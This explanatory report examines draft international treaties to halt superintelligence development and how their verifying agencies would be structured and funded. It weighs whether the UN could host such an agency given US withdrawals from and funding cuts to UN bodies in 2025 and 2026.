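# United States withdrawals from UN bodies and the viability of a UN-hosted AI halt agency

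## What is an AI halt agency, and what would it mean for the UN to host one?

An AI halt agency is a proposed international body that would verify and administer a treaty stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty is in force. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, published two detailed drafts in 2025. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) and is called the ISIA draft here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), called the coalition draft here, would put a council of the United States and China in charge. Whether the United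 Nations (UN) should host such an agency has become a practical question since January 2025, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has left or stopped funding many UN bodies, and the UN has run short of cash.

Under a halt, companies could keep running their existing models and building specialized systems such as self-driving cars. States would forbid the largest training runs and research that makes AI more capable in general. They would keep the ban until they judged it safe to lift, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a long record of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

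Advocates want a halt mainly because they doubt that alignment will be solved in time. Developers produce modern AI through automated training, so nobody can set its goals by hand. Advocates fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would disempower or kill humanity. They want a treaty because a company or country that stops alone falls behind the others. Some people who do not share the fear of extinction might still support a halt to avoid mass unemployment or a destabilizing arms race. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give away the American technological lead, expose secrets to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet.

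### Training compute

Both drafts use training compute as their measure. To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

The drafts set two main thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Anybody may train a model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking permission, the agency oversees runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and the treaty forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> covers further training of existing models. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>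 FLOP. They would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

That ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition draft, developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that other proposed treaty thresholds ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

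Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. It is useful because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because it comes from physical chips that few companies can make, so inspectors can find and count them. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and would fall below the threshold under which developers need no permission. A halt agency therefore has to revise the threshold, sometimes quickly, rather than just enforce a number fixed in a treaty. It also has to police research into better algorithms as well as chips.

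### What the agency would do

The agency's first job would be to track AI chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities and send the agency a register of locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction.

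The agency would also decide on training runs in the middle band. A government would report a planned run in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The coalition draft requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the facility. The ISIA draft is looser and not quite consistent. Its commentary says runs in the middle band must be reported but don't need approval, yet its articles treat thirty days of silence as consent and let the agency refuse a run if staff cannot see the data. Under either draft, the agency could order a pause if a model began to show worrying abilities.

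Both drafts assume that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to data centres, because the technology for monitoring chips remotely is immature. For undeclared sites, the drafts borrow the "challenge inspection" from the treaty banning chemical weapons. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the agency's executive council could order one, and the host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. No state would face more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

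When inspectors find a violation, the agency's staff assemble the evidence and its council decides what to do. The council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions, which extend to sabotage and air strikes on data centres. The agency would have no forces of its own, so member states or the UN Security Council would have to act.

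These requirements are demanding for any international body. Inspectors stationed in data centres must be paid every month, and monitoring would stop if the money ran out. They also need the right to enter the most valuable commercial buildings in the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place.

### Four degrees of connection to the UN

Who pays those salaries depends partly on how closely the agency is tied to the UN. International bodies get two kinds of funding. Assessed contributions are membership dues, called arrears when they are overdue. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2021) describes these dues as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it becomes a member. Voluntary contributions are whatever a government chooses to give, and the government can change its mind the next year. Assessed contributions are the safer base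 for a body that must work without interruption, though nobody can seize the money from a state that refuses to pay.

| Connection | Example | Who creates it | Who pays | Who joins or leaves | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN organ | International Law Commission | General Assembly or Security Council, by resolution | All UN members, through the UN's regular budget | No separate membership; a state can only stop taking part | The organ that created it |
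| Specialized agency | World Health Organization (WHO) | States, by treaty, with an agreement tying it to the UN | Its own members, plus voluntary donors | States that accept its constitution; exit under its own rules | Its own assembly, with reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council |
| UN-related organization | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States, by treaty | Its own members, plus voluntary donors | States that accept its statute; exit under the statute | Its own governing bodies, with reports to the General Assembly and, when appropriate, the Security Council |
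| Stand-alone treaty organization | International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) | States, by treaty | Its own members, plus voluntary donors | States that accept its statute; exit under the statute | Its own members |

A UN organ is the quickest option to set up. The United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, and the fifteen-member Security Council create whatever subsidiary organs they need, without ratification by any parliament. But the Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security, so an organ it created could not oblige a country to open a data centre to inspectors. The Security Council can bind all members under Chapter VII of the Charter, but such a decision requires nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council sent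 its own inspectors to oversee the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons, but Iraq had lost the war and had no veto. The United States and China, which have the most AI to inspect, could each veto such a decision.

Funding varies even among UN organs. The children's fund UNICEF and the UN Development Programme are part of the UN but depend on voluntary contributions. A halt agency set up the same way would be formally as close to the UN as possible, but its income would still depend on each donor's goodwill.

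The World Health Organization (WHO) is legally separate from the UN. Sixty-one states signed its *Constitution* (1946), which came into force in 1948 and declares the WHO a specialized agency under the UN Charter. The Congressional Research Service (2021) calls each of the fifteen specialized agencies legally independent, with its own constitution, membership and assessed budget, although many copy the UN's scale for dividing up dues. The General Assembly may examine an agency's administrative budget but can only make recommendations. A halt agency would fit this category awkwardly, because it would inspect data centres to avert a threat to world security, while the Charter describes specialized agencies as working in economic, social, cultural, educational, health "and related fields".

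The IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, is the closer model. States adopted its statute at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956. The statute, published in the United Nations treaty series, requires the IAEA to report every year to the General Assembly and to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence. Inspectors' findings can therefore formally reach the one body that can impose sanctions on every UN member. The OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons, also reports to the Council and the Assembly. The World Trade Organization belongs to the same category but has no obligation to report to the Assembly, according to the notes to the *UN System Chart* (2015).

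IRENA, an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy, does not appear on the United Nations' *UN System Chart* of March 2025, and its own assembly adopts its work programme. It still relies slightly on the UN, because its statute, in the copy held by the Austrian Parliament, opens membership to states that belong to the UN. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles, such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, were even further removed from the UN, since they left verification to the two governments.

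So an agency can be inside the UN to varying degrees, and the usual line between inside and outside is hard to locate. The 2025 chart describes both the WHO and the IAEA as "separate and independent" from the UN. A halt agency could also have some ties to the UN without others. Its founders could copy the UN's scale of dues without using UN money, as the ISIA draft proposes, or require it to report to the Security Council while keeping the General Assembly out of its affairs. For this report, whether the agency has its own budget may matter most. If the United States withholds its share of the UN's regular budget, every organ funded from that budget loses money, including those the United States does not object to. An agency with its own assessed budget loses American money only if the United States stops paying that agency.

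### Leaving an agency and leaving the UN

Memberships are separate in the same way. A state can leave the WHO and remain a full member of the UN because it joined them through different treaties. The presidential order of 7 January 2026 directed American withdrawal from 66 organizations, 31 of them listed as UN bodies, but did not affect the American seats in the Security Council and the General Assembly. The United States also stayed in the IAEA, as *Opting Out* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out.

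Many of the UN bodies on that list had no membership for the United States to give up. The memorandum (Federal Register, 2026) defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. In practice, according to CSIS, American diplomats stop attending meetings. The International Law Commission is on the list, but the UN's regular budget funds it, and the United States still owes its assessed share of that budget.

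The penalty for not paying UN dues is limited. Under Article 19 of the United Nations Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' worth of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. CSIS describes the article as suspending the membership of countries in arrears, which overstates the penalty. Article 19 does not apply to the Security Council, and expulsion from the UN requires the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto.

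If the United States left a halt agency and an American company then began a forbidden training run, the agency could report the run to the Security Council, but the United States could veto any response. China and Russia could use their vetoes in the same way. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on binding measures under Chapter VII.

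An American exit therefore raises two questions: whether the agency could operate without the United States, and whether the halt could hold. The first depends on whether the remaining members would pay for the agency, staff it and admit its inspectors. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. If the WHO loses a member, its work against disease in the remaining countries keeps its value. But advocates of a halt believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, endangers everyone. On that view, the agency could inspect every large data centre outside the United States and the halt could still fail inside the country.

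## Where do the draft halt treaties place their agency?

MIRI's two drafts would both create the agency outside the UN, through a new treaty. They differ mainly over who would run it. Under the ISIA draft it would be a council of fifteen states, and under the coalition draft it would be the United States and China alone. An older treaty text, from 2023, leaves the agency for governments to design later, though it has been mistaken for a UN version of the halt.

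### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling MIRI later chose. Scholefield and colleagues credit the text to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and call it a UN treaty.

Under the draft halt treaties, governments would deposit their ratifications with the UN Secretary-General, settle disputes by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, and report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council. But a depositary only keeps the official text and receives notices from governments that join or leave. The Secretary-General is also the depositary for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, is still separate from the UN.

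The treaty commits its parties only to negotiate in good faith about the agency. It does not specify who would sit on the agency's board, how they would vote, or whether the agency would join the UN system. In the meantime, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limit, but the treaty states no voting rule for these meetings. The parties would also have to agree on how to let independent evaluators into their countries. The treaty would take effect sixty days after a second state ratified it, so any two states could bring it into force without the United States or China, and with no inspectors in place.

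The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) could assign inspections to the IAEA, which was already more than ten years old when the treaty took effect, according to the annotations published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI has no such body, so MIRI's drafts create one in the treaty itself.

Besides enforcing the ban, Miotti's agency would study powerful AI systems, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a similar institution, which would be exclusive to its member states and the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The paper sets aside whether such a moratorium is politically feasible. Combining enforcement with AI research probably makes the agency harder to place anywhere, since governments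 would have to agree on who controls the world's only advanced AI as well as on who inspects data centres. The agencies in MIRI's drafts would test models built by others without building their own.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published with the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. A second phase would add international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. National regulators would therefore exist before the international body, and the choice of host would matter less in the early years.

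### The ISIA draft: fifteen seats and no veto

The ISIA draft sets out a full structure for its agency, modelled in outline on the OPCW, with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The conference would meet at least once a year to set general policy, adopt the budget and elect most of the council. Each state would have one vote in the conference, so the United States would have the same voting power as Ireland.

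The ISIA's council would do most of the governing. Five of its fifteen seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference would fill the other ten by region for two-year terms. The Security Council has the same size, the same division into permanent and elected members, and the same two-year terms. The annotations, however, trace the arrangement to the "NPT's Board of Governors". This must mean the IAEA's board, since the NPT has none, but the IAEA's board has thirty-five members.

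The voting is different because no member has a veto. If all fifteen members attend, an ordinary decision, such as ordering an inspection of a suspected site, needs eight votes, and appointing or dismissing the Director-General needs ten. The ten elected members could therefore outvote all five permanent ones, and the United States could have to open a data centre to inspectors even if it voted against the inspection. It would keep one way to delay the inspection, because the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The agency would maintain lists of acceptable inspectors in advance, but the draft has no rule for a state that accepts nobody.

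The Security Council's five permanent members may not be the right countries to give guaranteed seats. According to the annotations, the NPT would have struggled without them because they were also the five original nuclear powers. Only two of them lead in AI. Most AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, as MIRI notes in its summary. The Netherlands would still have to win an election to get a seat, even though Russia would be guaranteed one.

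Taiwan would have no seat under either draft, although the halt could hardly work without it. MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors without signing. Taiwan already does this for its nuclear facilities, under a three-way arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. That arrangement is a good precedent, but it relies on American cooperation.

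The secretariat would have unusual power for an international staff. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. The annotations concede that governments may refuse to give an international organization this much authority, or may doubt its independence from its most powerful members. They mention a looser alternative, in which the agency would set the limits and states would make their own arrangements for verification.

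### The coalition draft: a council of two

Scher and colleagues chose roughly that alternative. Their Executive Council starts with the United States and China, which set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General by consensus. Either country can veto any decision by the technical body, the counterpart of the ISIA's secretariat. The council can admit more members later.

Other countries may join the agreement but get no vote. They can send the council recommendations, attend a review conference every three years, and join the council's discussions if it invites them. The council can amend the agreement without their consent. In return, they would get security and access to the AI hardware that the agreement permits. Countries that stayed out would lose that access and might face sanctions.

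The coalition draft's technical body has seven divisions with the same names as the ISIA's, but it is weaker. The ISIA would be the main verifier. Under the coalition draft, the parties carry out inspections themselves, with help from their intelligence services, while the technical body sets standards, collects declarations and coordinates the work. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, whereas the ISIA would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A French company training a medium-sized model under the coalition draft would therefore in effect be showing its code to the American and Chinese governments, rather than to an international secretariat as it would under the ISIA draft.

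Consensus also lets China and the United States protect themselves. Because both must agree, either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose independent verification as a remedy. Each government would use its own intelligence services to watch the other, which requires nobody's permission, and they expect both governments to insist on this anyway. It would probably expose a large secret data centre. It is a weaker safeguard against a few researchers working on better algorithms with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues warn that such small efforts would be harder to notice.

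They also present consensus as a defence against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It is, but it also makes tightening them just as hard, and the compute threshold will have to fall as algorithms improve. The Director-General could lower the threshold in an emergency, but after thirty days one objection would restore the old limit.

### What changed between the drafts, and why

The two texts share much of their wording, including the main thresholds and most of the precedents. They differ mostly in who decides and who checks.

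| | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Other parties | One vote each in the conference | No vote |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Main verifier | The agency | The parties, above all the United States and China |
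| Amendments | No party may object | The council alone decides |
| Who pays dues | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members only |

In August 2025, Scher (2025) presented a draft with an international body modelled on the IAEA in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and remarked in passing that the American and Soviet nuclear treaties had worked without one. The ISIA draft appeared with the book in September, and Scher and colleagues published the coalition draft on 18 November.

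The two structures address somewhat different questions. According to its annotations, the ISIA draft illustrates what controls could look like if leaders around the world recognized the danger, so it assumes that many states would want to join. The annotations already include the option of starting with only the United States and China, which would require each country to give up the least autonomy and provide the least transparency.

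Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the coalition draft's design. The United States and China lead the world in AI by a wide margin, so no agreement could work without them, and both would have outsized influence whatever its terms. Each would want to verify the other's compliance for itself. An agreement with fewer decision-makers would also be easier to modify as the technology changed. Scher and colleagues preferred to leave further council seats to negotiation, since other powerful states would join only if it suited their interests. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published six days after the draft, compares the arrangement to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat, which MIRI's team considers a better model than nonproliferation treaties.

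None of these reasons concerns American withdrawals from UN bodies. The largest group of withdrawals, in the January 2026 memorandum, came seven weeks after the coalition draft and cannot have prompted it. The memorandum did not visibly change MIRI's position either. MIRI's May 2026 summary still describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries.

Speed is the least convincing reason for a two-member council. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the fifteen-member council could override an objection after a day of seeking consensus, whereas either member of a two-member council could block a decision indefinitely. The stronger argument is that the smaller council would be more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, because no majority of other states could impose an inspection on them and neither would have to rely on an international secretariat for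 information about the other. But the council would end if either country left.

A deal between the two would not be enough by itself either. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to follow once the two leaders agree. MIRI has also argued that the agreement does not need every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. That argument applies to small holdouts but not to the Netherlands or Taiwan, which under this draft would have strong leverage over the chip supply but no vote.

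### What MIRI's drafts keep of the UN

Both drafts let states appeal to the Security Council. Before sabotaging or bombing an AI project, a state would normally have to try milder measures like sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Council, but it could skip them in an emergency.

Both drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify the use of force. This stretches the article, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". The drafts extend it to pre-emptive strikes on a data centre, on the theory that a superintelligence would leave no time to respond afterwards. The parties would promise one another not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the Charter would still protect a country that had not joined the treaty.

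Both agencies would begin as stand-alone treaty organizations with few institutional ties to the UN. Neither draft includes a relationship agreement with the UN or requires the agency to report to the General Assembly or the Security Council, as the IAEA must. The commentaries say only that the council's recommendations may go to those two bodies. The ISIA's founders could still negotiate a UN connection later. Its council seats and scale of dues already follow UN practice, but the coalition draft drops both features.

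### Proposals for a UN convention

Other proposals start from the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency similar to the IAEA in 2023, as Miotti notes. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation (2022)* proposed an international convention on AI and called the UN "a natural choice" to oversee it, but said the convention could instead grow from a smaller agreement under another organization, with more countries joining over time.

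The most developed idea of this kind is a framework convention, like the UN's climate convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and then negotiate specific duties in separate protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that it lists nine possible protocols and sorts AI development by risk. Only an international laboratory could proceed above one level of risk. Nobody could proceed above a higher level until adequate safeguards existed, which amounts to a conditional halt.

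The General Assembly could start such a process, as it did for the climate convention, and the United States has no veto there. But the resulting treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and a state can accept a framework convention while refusing its protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. A ban on superintelligence would be comparable to the Kyoto Protocol because it would impose the burdensome obligations.

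So far, UN members have committed themselves to something much milder. Their 2024 Global Digital Compact promised an independent scientific panel to build a shared understanding of the evidence on AI. Inspection would require much more. According to *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models (2023)*, a working paper from the UN's own university, the obstacle is that a few private companies, mostly American, hold most of the computing power and safety expertise. The paper also concludes that no existing international institution could simply be copied.

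Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would give the job to a network of AI safety institutes instead of a new central agency. These are government bodies that already test advanced models in several countries, and the treaty would give the network authority to pause development when the risks were unacceptable. The network would be quicker to set up than a new organization and would not depend on the UN's budget. But it is less suited to a halt, partly because China has no official national institute, although several Chinese organizations do similar work. An institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the United States and China would each have to rely on the other's officials to examine their own country's companies.

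## Which UN bodies has the United States left or stopped funding, and which has it kept?

Since January 2025 the United States has left the WHO and the Human Rights Council, stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, given notice that it will leave UNESCO, and ordered its officials to stop participating in 31 more UN bodies. It is still a UN member and keeps its Security Council veto. None of the orders covers the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the specialized agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A halt agency would most resemble these kinds of body.

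### The orders of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The UN received the formal letter that week, and the exit was due in January 2026, as Ahmad (2025) reported in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision*. The exit went ahead, and by July 2026 the Reuters report *Diplomatic efforts seek to avert Trump split with UN refugee agency* (Farge, Le Poidevin and colleagues, 2026) listed the WHO among dozens of UN entities that Trump had left.

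On 4 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14199. It barred future funding for UNRWA, which runs schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees, and ended American participation in the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. The United States held no seat on the council at the time because its term had expired at the end of 2024. UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) reports that, under the order, the United States would not seek a seat, would stop funding the council and would abolish the post of American representative there.

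The order also required the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty it had joined, and to recommend within six months which to leave. Nearly 200 organizations came under review, according to Brett Schaefer, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute. Schaefer (2026) writes in *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* that the review missed its August deadline and that scores of organizations did not know whether the United States would remain a member or keep funding them.

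On 22 July 2025 the State Department gave separate notice that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, for the third time. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) gave the effective date as the end of December 2026. In early December 2026 the withdrawal had not yet taken effect, and Washington had announced no reversal. A Chinese report relaying AP on 30 September, 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the announced exits.

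The United States cut funding faster than it gave up memberships. For the 2025 financial year, the State Department had $437 million for voluntary contributions to international organizations, including the UN Development Programme. It committed none of the money, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and Congress cancelled all of it in July 2025. The administration also cut its budget for core funding, which is mostly membership dues. In 2024 that budget was $4.0 billion for 74 organizations. For 2026, the Center for Global Development found, the administration asked Congress for $1.0 billion for 25 organizations, with more to be added after the review. The figures include organizations outside the UN and are budget plans, not records of actual payments.

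### The January 2026 memorandum

Trump published the first results of the review on 7 January 2026, five months late. The memorandum, as printed in the Federal Register, orders American departments to withdraw from 35 non-UN organizations and 31 UN ones "as soon as possible". It is an instruction to officials and does not itself withdraw the country from anything, as the law professor Jean Galbraith explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026). Sorted by subject, the UN half looks like this:

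| Subject | UN bodies on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, trade and development | Department of Economic and Social Affairs; regional commissions for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific, and Western Asia; UN Conference on Trade and Development; International Trade Centre; Office of the Special Adviser on Africa; UN Human Settlements Programme | 9 |
| Climate, energy and natural resources | Framework Convention on Climate Change; the programme on emissions from deforestation; UN Energy; UN Oceans; UN Water | 5 |
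| Women, children and population | UN Women; UN Population Fund; special representatives on children in armed conflict, sexual violence in conflict, and violence against children | 5 |
| Peace, law and arms | Peacebuilding Commission; Peacebuilding Fund; International Law Commission; the mechanism that finishes the work of the war crimes tribunals; Register of Conventional Arms | 5 |
| Research, training and coordination | UN University; Institute for Training and Research; System Staff College; Chief Executives Board | 4 |
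| Democracy, culture and minorities | Democracy Fund; Alliance of Civilizations; Permanent Forum on People of African Descent | 3 |

The number 31 overstates the break. UN Water, UN Energy, UN Oceans and the Chief Executives Board are forums where officials from different UN agencies coordinate their work, and no government belongs to them. Five more of the 31 are offices of the UN's own staff: the economic department, the adviser on Africa and the three special representatives. The United States can stop making voluntary contributions to these bodies, but Galbraith argues that a member may not withhold the part of its regular dues that funds bodies it dislikes.

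The climate convention is different because it is a treaty with its own members. Every other country belongs to it, and the US Senate approved it in 1992. Galbraith expects the United States to leave formally, which the convention allows with one year's notice. The day after the memorandum, the Treasury announced that the United States would also leave the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund of its kind, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

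The memorandum's division between UN and non-UN bodies is unreliable. It lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, as a non-UN body, although two UN bodies founded it. It also lists Education Cannot Wait, a fund that UNICEF hosts, as non-UN. Counting only the bodies listed as UN therefore understates how many of the targets had links to the UN.

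Two of the UN entries are somewhat relevant to a halt. The UN University published the working paper that explored a UN role in governing advanced AI models. The Register of Conventional Arms is a small transparency scheme for a dangerous technology. It has no inspectors and collects voluntary reports from governments on the weapons they import and export.

### What the list leaves out

The list of 66 names does not include the UN itself, the General Assembly, the Security Council or any specialized agency. Trump had already announced withdrawals from two specialized agencies, the WHO and UNESCO, but the list also omits the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the International Labour Organization (ILO). It leaves out the IAEA and the OPCW, the two inspectorates that MIRI's researchers used as models, and the main humanitarian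 agencies, including UNICEF, the World Food Programme and the refugee agency UNHCR.

The memorandum's list of bodies to leave includes four of the UN's five regional commissions and omits the one for Europe. IISD reported that the United States would remain a member of the European commission under the memorandum, but the text contains no such commitment. The administration did not publish a list of bodies to keep, and according to the memorandum, Trump's review of further findings "remains ongoing". In June 2026, Schaefer described the ILO and many other major organizations as still unsure of both American participation and American funding.

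In most cases, "kept" means only that the United States has not ordered an exit. A body in this category can still lose its US funding, because an administration can leave it out of the budget request without withdrawing from it.

### The reasons for leaving and for staying

The administration gave specific reasons for its 2025 exits. Trump's order on the WHO cited the agency's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American dues. On the Human Rights Council, the State Department cited anti-American rhetoric, antisemitism and leniency towards repressive governments, UNN reported. The department's statement on UNESCO, Bruce's *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural Organization* (2025), objected to the agency's social and cultural causes, its attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and its admission of Palestine. Administrations of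 both parties have opposed Palestine's membership since 2011, as Cottiero and Haggard (2025) point out in *Here We Go Again*.

The reasons given for the 66 bodies in the memorandum are much vaguer. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, accuses many of them of promoting radical climate policies, "global governance" and ideological programmes that conflict with American sovereignty. It also says, more mildly, that some work on important problems but do it badly, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Galbraith notes that neither the memorandum nor the accompanying press releases explain the objection to any individual body, so we can't tell whether the Register of Conventional Arms is on the list because officials thought it useless, expensive or a threat to sovereignty. Supporters of a halt agency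 would want to know, because an agency can fix waste more easily than it can stop limiting what states may do.

The United States has given fewer reasons for staying in UN bodies than for leaving them. The clearest came in July 2026, when a State Department spokesperson told Farge and colleagues that the United States works with UNHCR, as with many other organizations, when this is "useful to advance U.S. foreign policy interests or save lives". The spokesperson added that the government would keep evaluating its role in international organizations.

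By that test, there is an obvious case for staying in the security and technical bodies. The IAEA's inspections aim mostly to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The ITU's rules reduce interference with American satellites, and if the United States left, it would lose influence over telecommunications standards to rivals such as China. These reasons are inferences from what the agencies do, since the memorandum contains no explanation for sparing them.

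Schaefer makes a similar case for the ILO from the conservative side. He considers it largely superfluous for American workers and rates it as useful rather than vital. It is useful, in his view, because American negotiators can put its labour standards into trade agreements, and because it has criticized China's treatment of Uyghurs more bluntly than most UN bodies have.

### Disputes since the memorandum

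The United States has kept its ties with UNHCR, but according to Farge and colleagues, who spoke to eight anonymous sources, the administration considered cutting them in the weeks before 20 July 2026. Five of the sources said the threat arose from a disagreement over who should be deputy high commissioner. Washington had backed Simon Hankinson, a former foreign service officer who accused the agency of pursuing a "mass migration agenda". António Guterres and the head of UNHCR chose another American, the career diplomat Tressa Rae Finerty.

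UNHCR told its supporters that Washington might blacklist it, which would end American funding, and might leave its governing Executive Committee. It asked them to contact people they knew in the administration. Several sources had expected a decision in mid-July, but none came, and the State Department said its engagement had not changed. UNHCR told member states that its American deputy had asked the US authorities for a partial waiver so that she could take part in multilateral meetings attended by State Department officials.

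A US exit from UNHCR was seriously discussed despite the agency's humanitarian purpose and the money it received from the United States, which gave $868 million in 2025, about a quarter of the agency's contributions. In a statement to UNHCR in October 2025, the United States set out what it wanted in return, asking the agency to concentrate on shelter, food and medical care for refugees and calling for changes to the global rules on asylum.

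A similar dispute affected the ILO, where an American has traditionally held one of the deputy director-general posts. Schaefer reports that in 2025 the United States approached the ILO's head about replacing the American in that post, a former adviser to President Biden, with Nels Nordquist. He blames the unfinished review for weakening the American position there. The United States was poorly placed to ask for a senior post while it would not commit to membership.

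On 24 July 2026, the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to give Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, another four years, even though the United States had threatened to reassess its funding and engagement (Brunnstrom, 2026, *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*). Türk had called for investigations into deaths in American immigration custody.

In November the United States refused to take part in the Human Rights Council's regular review of its human rights record. Every UN member undergoes this review, whether or not it sits on the council, and no country had completely shunned one before, as AP's *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026) reported. The council then agreed to postpone the review, according to AP's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record after Trump administration snub* (2026). The review is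 far milder than an inspection, but both depend on the cooperation of the country being examined.

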